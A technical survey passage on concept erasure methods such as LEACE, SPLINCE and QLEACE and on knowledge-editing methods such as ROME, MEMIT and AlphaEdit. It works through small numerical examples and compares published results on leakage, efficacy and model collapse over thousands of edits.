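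The next layer of a network can do the same. If two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), their outputs sum to |x₁|, which is 1 when the concept is present and 2 when it is absent. A linear classifier on that layer can therefore detect the concept perfectly.

Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each eraser changes the activations that later layers receive. *LEACE* therefore fits the first eraser, runs the model with it in place to get the next layer's activations, fits the second eraser on those, and so on. This removes the concept's linear traces at each edited point, but the layers in between can still use nonlinear traces.

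The main experiment scrubbed part of speech from the input to every transformer block in seven language models. It used about 4 million tokens for fitting and another 4 million for evaluation. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Random erasure removes a random subspace with as many dimensions as the concept. The last column is the loss of a model that predicts using only how common each token is.

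| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
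| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL meet the same condition at every block, but SAL increases LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.51 bits more than LEACE does. Linear erasure therefore did not require that additional damage. It is harder to say how much of LEACE's own increase of 1.04 bits is a side effect, since part of speech helps to predict the next word. In three of the four Pythia models, even LEACE made predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone, which suggests considerable damage beyond the loss of one grammatical feature.

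Unlike SAL, LEACE can lengthen activations, because its projection is oblique rather than orthogonal. In the four-activation example, LEACE's matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 1). In early scrubbing experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model produced invalid numbers. The remedy was to mix LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture still satisfies PΣxz = 0 because both matrices do.

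### Information that correlates with the concept

Erasing a concept can damage the signal for anything correlated with it. A study by He and colleagues examined this using chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

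Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, so the score contains information about the tube, which linear guardedness does not allow. One way to make the averages equal is to lower the score by 0.77 on every image with a tube.

| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Overall average |
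|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Patients with a collapsed lung and a tube now score only 0.23 higher than patients with neither, which makes diagnosis harder. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score also shows who has a tube.

He and colleagues prove that no eraser avoids this conflict. If the task and the concept are correlated, an eraser that achieves linear guardedness must either remove the whole linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable among inputs with the same task label. This may be why the gender gap grew again when the profession classifier was retrained, since gender could still be readable within each profession. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the concept remained detectable among inputs with the same task label after LEACE in all four vision models.

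Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the concept linearly unreadable within each task group but leaves whatever the task reveals about it. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the task performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Leakage within the groups stayed close to LEACE's, within a margin they had set in advance.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures the interference between two concepts directly. Pont and Garth record how much a classifier for one concept improves on a constant guess, erase the other concept with LEACE, and calculate the share of the improvement that disappears. If the improvement falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the interference is 0.2. Transforming the activations to reduce interference before erasing the concept raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by an average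 of 21.89 percentage points, with a similar amount of leakage.

### Concepts that fill the whole space

LEACE removes one direction to erase a yes-or-no concept, and at most k − 1 directions to erase a concept with k categories. But a concept can be a vector with as many dimensions as the activation. If the covariance matrix Σxz then has full rank, PΣxz = 0 only when P is zero, so LEACE deletes all the information in the activation.

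In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations for raw medical data with its activations for the features that doctors use, in order to remove the overlap and see what else the raw data contributed. In their four-dimensional example, the doctors' vector contains an exact copy of the raw-data vector's first entry and noisy versions of the other three, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. LEACE deletes all four entries, although the doctors' versions of the last two explain only 9% of the variance in each.

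Their method removes only directions whose correlation with the doctors' vector, after whitening both, reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would remove the first two entries and leave the others intact. Some correlation therefore remains, so the result is not linearly guarded. Nonlinear traces also remain. When they trained networks on images built from the same four factors, a linear readout recovered only 5% of the variance of the factor meant to be removed, but a quadratic readout recovered 82%.

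### Quadratic erasure can backfire

QLEACE, a quadratic version of LEACE, equalises the variances and covariances as well as the averages. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE left the values 1 and −1 with the concept and 2 and −2 without it, so the variances are 1 and 4. QLEACE would rescale both pairs to 1.5 and −1.5, which removes the concept completely.

QLEACE has to transform each class differently, which can introduce new clues about the class label. Suppose the pixels in two classes of images both range from 0 to 255, and QLEACE stretches one class's range and shrinks the other's. Any value outside the shrunken range must then come from the stretched class.

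In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this by erasing class information from images and training new networks on them. They measured the area under the learning curve, which is higher when learning is slower. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with normalised pixel values. ALF-QLEACE is an approximate version of QLEACE that treats every image alike. The gradient-based method adjusts the images directly.

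| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (simple feed-forward network) | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE slowed the two simpler networks the most, but ConvNeXt learned much faster from the erased images than from the originals. In the main experiments, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned slowly under QLEACE. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than it did with unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also occurred in all the two- and three-layer MLPs on another dataset, so it does not require a sophisticated architecture.

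LEACE consistently slowed learning across the experiments, although the increase for ConvNeXt in the table is within the variation between runs. All of these networks learned from the edited data. QLEACE might backfire less on a frozen model, which has not learned to use the new clues, but a classifier trained on the edited activations could exploit those clues.

### Preserving a chosen task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. For a task label y, their method SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version) requires

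PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

Among the matrices that satisfy both, it chooses the one that changes the activations least:

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U span the whitened directions orthogonal to those of the concept. The columns of V span the task's whitened directions and all directions orthogonal to both the task's and the concept's. This construction works only if the task's directions and the concept's do not overlap completely.

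In the four-activation example, suppose the task is to predict x₂, whose covariance with the activation is (1, 2). LEACE turns each activation into (x₁, x₁), which changes the covariance to (1, 1). SPLINCE turns each activation into (x₁, 2x₁), which keeps the covariance at (1, 2), but its average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

SPLINCE retains no more information here than LEACE, because both results depend only on x₁. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE, because all three remove the same directions. The choice of method matters when later layers are frozen, as they usually are when someone edits a language model. A frozen readout of the second entry would get x₁ after LEACE and 2x₁ after SPLINCE.

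They tested this at the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts about professions. The concept to erase was the gender stereotype attached to a profession, such as the link between "plumber" and men. The information to keep was the gender that the word itself conveys, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

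| Model | Score | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual gender | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual gender | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual gender | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

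All three methods removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE left the strongest effect of factual gender, but in both Llama 2 models that effect was more than 50% stronger than before the edit, so keeping a covariance fixed in the activations did not keep the corresponding behaviour fixed. If the aim is to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, LEACE did better than SPLINCE in those two models but worse in Llama 3.

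Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers. The conflict that He and colleagues identified applies to SPLINCE too. When the concept and the task are correlated, SPLINCE must leave the concept readable within task groups because it keeps the linear signal for the task.

### Matching whole distributions

To defeat every classifier, an eraser must make the distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses an orthogonal projection trained to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Reducing this measure does not explicitly align the averages, so an orthogonal variant of LEACE can be applied first. The number of dimensions kept determines the balance between erasing the concept and preserving other information, and no single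 value is best.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives the maximum amount of information that can survive when a concept is completely erased. This maximum is the entropy of the activation given the concept, which is the uncertainty left about the activation once the concept is known. The four points in the two-dimensional example carry 2 bits of information, one of which is the concept, so at most 1 bit can survive.

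The paper's method reaches this limit when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. It pairs the points of the two groups and moves both points in each pair to the same location. For instance, it could move (1, 1) and (2, −1) to (1, 0), and (−1, 1) and (−2, −1) to (−1, 0). No classifier can then recover the concept, and the one bit of information that remains is the sign of the first entry.

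But the limit doesn't depend on which points are paired. Sending (2, −1) to (−1, 0) and (−2, −1) to (1, 0) would preserve just as much information in this sense, but it would reverse the sign of the first entry for every input without the concept. A frozen layer that uses this entry would then give the wrong result for half of all inputs.

The method also requires known distributions and assumes a finite set of possible activations. With real data, it has to estimate the distributions from samples, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. If the distributions aren't identical up to relabelling, it maps activations at random, which loses some information. In tests that removed gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI text embeddings, it leaked less information about the concept than the other methods did, and preserved about as much information as other nonlinear erasers.

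Even after perfect erasure, someone who knows more than the activation may still be able to recover the concept. In an example from He and colleagues, a task label and a concept are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the edited activation records only whether they differ. The activation alone contains no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

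## Editing facts inside the null space of stored knowledge

Knowledge editing rewrites single facts in a weight matrix, whereas concept erasure edits the activations of every input. AlphaEdit protects the other facts by making the weight change orthogonal to their keys. It builds on the earlier methods ROME and MEMIT, which reduce the disturbance to those facts but do not rule it out.

### A weight matrix as a memory

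A feed-forward layer uses an input matrix and an activation function to turn the activation into a longer vector k. An output matrix W then turns k into Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares each neuron in such a layer to a memory entry. The neuron's incoming weights are the key, which detects a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are the value, which holds the information stored for that pattern. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues instead treat the whole vector k as one key and Wk as its value.

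For example, if each value is a single number, the matrix W = (5, 7) stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). Because these keys are orthogonal, an engineer can replace the 5 without affecting the 7. But the matrix also returns 5 + 7 = 12 for the key (1, 1). If a third fact uses that key, any edit that changes one of the three values also changes at least one of the others.

### Writing a fact by least squares

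Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this view. To decide where to edit, they added noise to the subject of a factual statement, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored one clean activation at a time. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers mattered much more than attention.

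ROME therefore takes its key k\* from the subject's last token in a middle layer, averaged over 50 random preceding texts. It finds the new value v\* by gradient descent, searching for a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. ROME then changes W so that k\* returns exactly v\*, while keeping the total squared change in the other stored values as small as possible. The solution is

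D = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text.

With the three keys above, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Changing the value under (1, 0) from 5 to 7 gives D = (2, −1), so the new matrix is (7, 6). The value under (0, 1) falls from 7 to 6, and the value under (1, 1) rises from 12 to 13. Changing only the first weight would have left the value under (0, 1) unchanged but moved the value under (1, 1) by 2, giving a larger total squared error.

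Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements to write into a model. Three of its scores recur throughout this literature:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more likely than the true one.
- **Generalisation** is the same share for rephrased questions.
- **Specificity** is the share of questions about similar, unedited subjects for which the true answer is still more likely.

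In GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time, efficacy was 100% and generalisation was 96.4%. Specificity fell from 78.1% to 75.4%, so even a single edit sometimes affected neighbouring facts.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a few months later, writes thousands of facts at once. Let K₁ contain the new keys as columns, V₁ their intended values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ the changes still needed. MEMIT minimises the squared errors on old and new facts together, which gives

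D = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ. A larger λ preserves old facts better but makes the edit store new ones less completely. The default λ for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, is 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) points out that the derivation assumes the pretrained matrix is already the least-squares solution for the old facts.

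MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The edit to layer 3 makes a sixth of the change, the edit to layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer, since every edit alters what later layers receive. After 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 98.9%, generalisation was 88.6% and specificity was 73.7%, down from 83.5% before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left all three scores at about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

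### How interference between facts accumulates

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, explain why repeated ROME edits fail. If edit i has the key kᵢ and changes its own value by δᵢ, then n edits change the value under an unedited key k by

p(k₁, k)δ₁ + … + p(kₙ, k)δₙ, where p(kᵢ, k) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

The coefficient p is the fraction of an edit to one key that also applies to another. In the example, editing the key (1, 0) gives p = −0.5 for (0, 1) and p = 0.5 for (1, 1). The same sum, taken over later edits only, gives the damage to an already edited fact, so the earliest edits take the most damage.

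If every p were zero, each edit would change only its own fact. This requires the keys to be orthogonal after whitening by C. Keys that are orthogonal before whitening can still interfere, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do, while (1, 0) and (1, 2) do not interfere despite having a cosine of 0.45. If C is computed from exactly the stored keys and they are linearly independent, whitening makes them all orthogonal. With C computed this way, interference arises only when the keys are linearly dependent, as they must be when there are more facts than dimensions.

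Hu and colleagues calculated p for all pairs of 128 facts in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. The values clustered closer to zero in larger models. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". Hu and colleagues attribute this to closely related knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer runs in parallel with attention, so its key depends only on the current token. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where keys also depend on earlier tokens.

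Hu and colleagues describe the interference as growing linearly with the number of edits, but this is true only if the spillovers all point the same way. If their directions are random, the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, which can still destroy a stored fact after thousands of edits. When Hu and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly, the model's confidence in unrelated correct answers declined until it no longer gave them. This fits their explanation, but the experiment does not separate overlap from other effects of changing the same matrix many times.

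### AlphaEdit step by step

ROME and MEMIT accept some disturbance to old facts and minimise it. AlphaEdit allows only changes that cause none, at least on a sample of protected keys. For each matrix to be edited, Fang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and collect their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ. This has the same null space as K₀ᵀ but is much smaller than K₀, because its size depends on the length of a key and not on the number of facts.
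3. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keep those with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, and stack them as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Form the projector P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of a key that lies along these eigenvectors and removes the rest.
5. Find the new keys K₁ and the needed changes R as in MEMIT, and solve for an update of the form DP.

The two null spaces in step 2 are the same because xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx is the squared length of K₀ᵀx. If K₀K₀ᵀx is zero, this length is zero, so x is orthogonal to every protected key.

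The update minimises

‖DPK₁ − R‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖²,

where Kₚ contains the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing. The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

DP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP,

and therefore

DP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, which comes from the size term. MEMIT's C₀ does not appear because P already protects the old facts. An engineer can compute P once per matrix and reuse it for every later edit.

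### An edit that leaves two keys unchanged

Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and W = (1, 1, 0), which returns 1 for the first key and 2 for the second. K₀K₀ᵀ has rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Up to scaling, its only eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (0, 0, 1), so P keeps the third entry of a key and sets the other two to zero.

The new fact has the key k = (2, 1, 2), for which W returns 3. The intended value is 8, so R = 5. For a single new key and no earlier edits, the closed form simplifies to

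DP = R(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + s), where s is the squared length of Pk.

Here Pk = (0, 0, 2) and s = 4, so DP = (0, 0, 2) and the new matrix is (1, 1, 2). It still returns 1 and 2 for the protected keys. For the new key it returns 7, which is 80% of the way from 3 to 8.

In general, the written share is s/(1 + s), so it shrinks as the new key overlaps more with the protected ones. All four keys below have length 3.

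| New key | Squared length inside the null space | Share of the change written |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 90% |
| (2, 1, 2) | 4 | 80% |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| (1.8, 2.4, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The last key is a combination of the protected keys, so protecting them also fixes its value. Without the size term, AlphaEdit could write the full change for the other three keys, but a key with a smaller component in the null space needs a larger update. The update for (2, 2, 1) would have to be three times as large as the one for (0, 0, 3), so it would also disturb unprotected inputs more.

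AlphaEdit protects earlier edits less than the sampled facts, because its formula penalises changes to earlier edits but does not prevent them. Suppose the engineer has already edited (2, 1, 2) and now edits (1, 2, 2), which has the same component inside the null space. Without the term for earlier edits, AlphaEdit would write 80% of the new change and shift the earlier fact by the same amount. With the term, both figures fall to 4/9, or 44%. The earlier fact still changes, although Fang and colleagues state that previously updated knowledge remains unaffected.

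MEMIT would also leave both protected keys unchanged in the first edit and reach the intended value of 8. When an exact null space exists and the new keys have independent components inside it, ordinary least squares can already write the new facts without disturbing the old ones. The projection matters when eigenvalues are small but not zero. In that case, MEMIT penalises changes along each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue, whereas AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues up to the cutoff as zero and prevents any change along the remaining directions.

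### What the proof covers and what it assumes

Fang and colleagues prove that if the null space is exact, DPK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then returns the same values as before for every sampled key and every linear combination of sampled keys. If the values match at every edited matrix and token position, the later layers produce the same answer as before. For real facts, the guarantee depends on four further assumptions.

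AlphaEdit takes keys from the subject's last token in layers that earlier experiments identified. In tests of MEMIT, editing late feed-forward layers or attention layers worked considerably worse. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, caution that the layer these methods edit may not be where the model stored the original fact.

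The proof does not cover a fact whose key lies outside the span of the sampled keys. A more representative sample protects more facts, but it also makes editing harder. The new fact's key comes from the same layer and often from similar text, so a sample that represents such text well leaves less of that key in the null space.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that a key usually has four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-J, a key has 16,384 entries. A sample of 100,000 keys can easily span all 16,384 dimensions, which leaves only the zero vector in the exact null space. AlphaEdit relies on the keys varying very little along many directions, so its protection is approximate and edits can still affect stored knowledge.

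AlphaEdit assumes that the layer adds the output of W directly to the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises this output first, which Suresh and Hariharan suggest as a reason why AlphaEdit worked poorly on that model. Normalisation rescales the old part of the output along with the added part, so the stream does not receive exactly the intended change. This disrupts writing new facts, but old facts stay protected because the edit does not change W's output for their keys.

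### The original results

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in each of three models, in 20 consecutive batches of 100. The table gives the CounterFact scores in percent.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J 6B | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
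| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on every measure, with the largest gains in Llama 3. Some of the damage from MEMIT probably came from editing in many rounds. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, MEMIT's specificity was 73.7%, higher than when 2,000 facts were written in 20 batches.

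AlphaEdit also preserved the model's general abilities. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on six language tasks, such as judging grammar and the sentiment of film reviews. Scores held steady through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit but approached zero after 2,000 with the other methods. Adding the projection to MEMIT and two other methods improved the edited models' general abilities by 43% on average and their editing scores by 28%. Later tests with more edits and newer models gave less favourable results.

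AlphaEdit still changed some similar facts. Its specificity on CounterFact was 8 to 22 points below that of the unedited models. On a second dataset, zsRE, accuracy on unrelated facts rose slightly in all three models, for example from 31.9% to 32.6% in Llama 3. But when Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, they warned that this measure is insensitive to damage. It draws unrelated facts from a very large pool, whereas an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. CounterFact tests these related subjects, whose keys may lie outside the sample's span or overlap with the edited keys inside the approximate null space.

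## How null-space editing holds up over thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. In studies published in 2026 that tested 5,000 or 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit eventually broke Llama 3 8B, while the older GPT-J still recalled most of its edits. Part of the damage comes from small errors that add up, because the null space is only approximate.

### How leakage builds up

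*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces these errors to the eigenvalue cutoff. AlphaEdit needs a cutoff because K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix computed from the protected keys, usually has full rank. The cutoff is 0.01 in the original paper and 0.02 in the released code.

Liu and colleagues measure the leakage of an edit D as ‖DK₀‖, the size of the change in the values stored under the protected keys. Its square is the sum, over the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, of each eigenvalue times the squared length of D along that eigenvector. If D has length 3 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01, the leakage is √(9 × 0.01) = 0.3. A hundred such edits typically leak about 3 in total if their signs are random, and 30 if their signs are the same.

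Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection. This can happen because MEMIT penalises leakage directly. Its penalty is 15,000‖DK₀‖², so a change of length d along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 adds a penalty of 150d². AlphaEdit does not restrict changes along this direction and penalises only the size of the update, which adds 10d² in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

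Suppose a new key has the value 2 along this direction and zero elsewhere, and the stored value must change by 1. Minimising (2d − 1)² plus the cost gives d = 2/14 = 0.143 for AlphaEdit and d = 2/154 = 0.013 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit therefore both writes eleven times as much of the new fact and leaks eleven times as much.

### When edited models break down

Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. The table shows efficacy, the percentage of CounterFact edits that were successful by this measure. All three methods include a term that discourages changes to earlier edits. BetaEdit is their repaired version of AlphaEdit.

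| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 300 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit failed before MEMIT in Llama 3 and Qwen3, but lasted much longer in GPT-J. The dataset matters too. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 84.2% after 5,000 zsRE edits, though this fell to zero by 10,000. Even BetaEdit damaged other facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the share of neighbouring questions with the correct top answer fell from 21.8% to 10.2%.

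Suresh and Hariharan used the original, more lenient measure, which requires only that the new answer be more likely than the old one. They confirmed the original scores after 2,000 edits. Efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 99.3%, while specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. After 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all between 49% and 50%.

A model that ranks the two answers at random would also score about 50% on all three. So although Suresh and Hariharan measured 49% and Liu and colleagues measured 0%, their models could be equally broken.

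Past about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities. Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short texts, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at deciding what to refuse, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

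A model that always chose the same letter would score 0.1 on MMLU if F1 is averaged over the four letters. That letter would be right a quarter of the time and have an F1 score of 0.4, and the other three would have 0. Liu and colleagues also report 10% for their collapsed models. GPT-J scored only about 25% even when its edits worked, so MMLU could hardly show whether editing had damaged its knowledge.

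Damage can appear earlier. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 47.4% on MMLU and from 73.5% to 37.5% on school mathematics problems. Fang and colleagues had found steady scores on their language tasks up to the same number of edits, so when damage appears depends on the model version and the test.

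How well AlphaEdit holds up probably also depends on the batch size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, edited Llama 3 in rounds of 100 facts. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on general language tasks collapsed only after 8,000 CounterFact edits, and efficacy on zsRE was still 90.6% after 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time and measured 0% after the same number of edits. Editing 10,000 facts in rounds of 100 takes 100 updates instead of 10,000, so the method computes its keys and target values from an already altered model less often. However, the two groups' set-ups may differ in other ways.

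### Unresolved results in the reproduction study

Some of Suresh and Hariharan's results at 5,000 edits are hard to believe. The table shows two-way efficacy on CounterFact in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models performed at chance after 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an evaluation error.

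Other studies suggest an error at 5,000 edits, at least for two of the models. After that many edits, Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J with a stricter criterion, and Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, measured 97.1% for GPT-2 XL. The scores at 10,000 edits are more credible for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan found generalisation of 89.7% and 60.8% in these models, close to Zhang and colleagues' 86.8% and 56.9%.

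Suresh and Hariharan also could not reproduce the original text-quality scores. Their edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits. Llama 3 scored 3.4 on how well its generated text fit the edited fact, compared with 32.4 in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to a text-generation function that may handle prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text.

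A fault in the evaluation code explains at least some of this gap. Zhang and colleagues measured 24.2 for the unedited Llama 3, whereas Suresh and Hariharan had measured 3.6. It is unclear whether AlphaEdit also damages the model's writing after 2,000 edits. Efficacy and specificity compare the probabilities of short answers, so they could miss such damage.

AlphaEdit worked well on some newer models but not others. In Qwen2.5 3B, efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. In Gemma 2 2B, efficacy was 45.3%, below chance, and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan tentatively attribute the poor results to Gemma's extra normalisation layer. This could explain the low efficacy, but it less clearly explains the drop in specificity.

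AlphaEdit's reported failure on Phi-3 is weak evidence against the method, because that model scored near chance on CounterFact before any editing.

### How much protection comes from the projection

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) found that AlphaEdit's projector is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, where keys have 14,336 entries, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff. If there were 50, the projector would leave the other 99.7% of directions open to edits. This fits the leakage Liu and colleagues measured, since edits can use many directions along which protected keys still vary a little.

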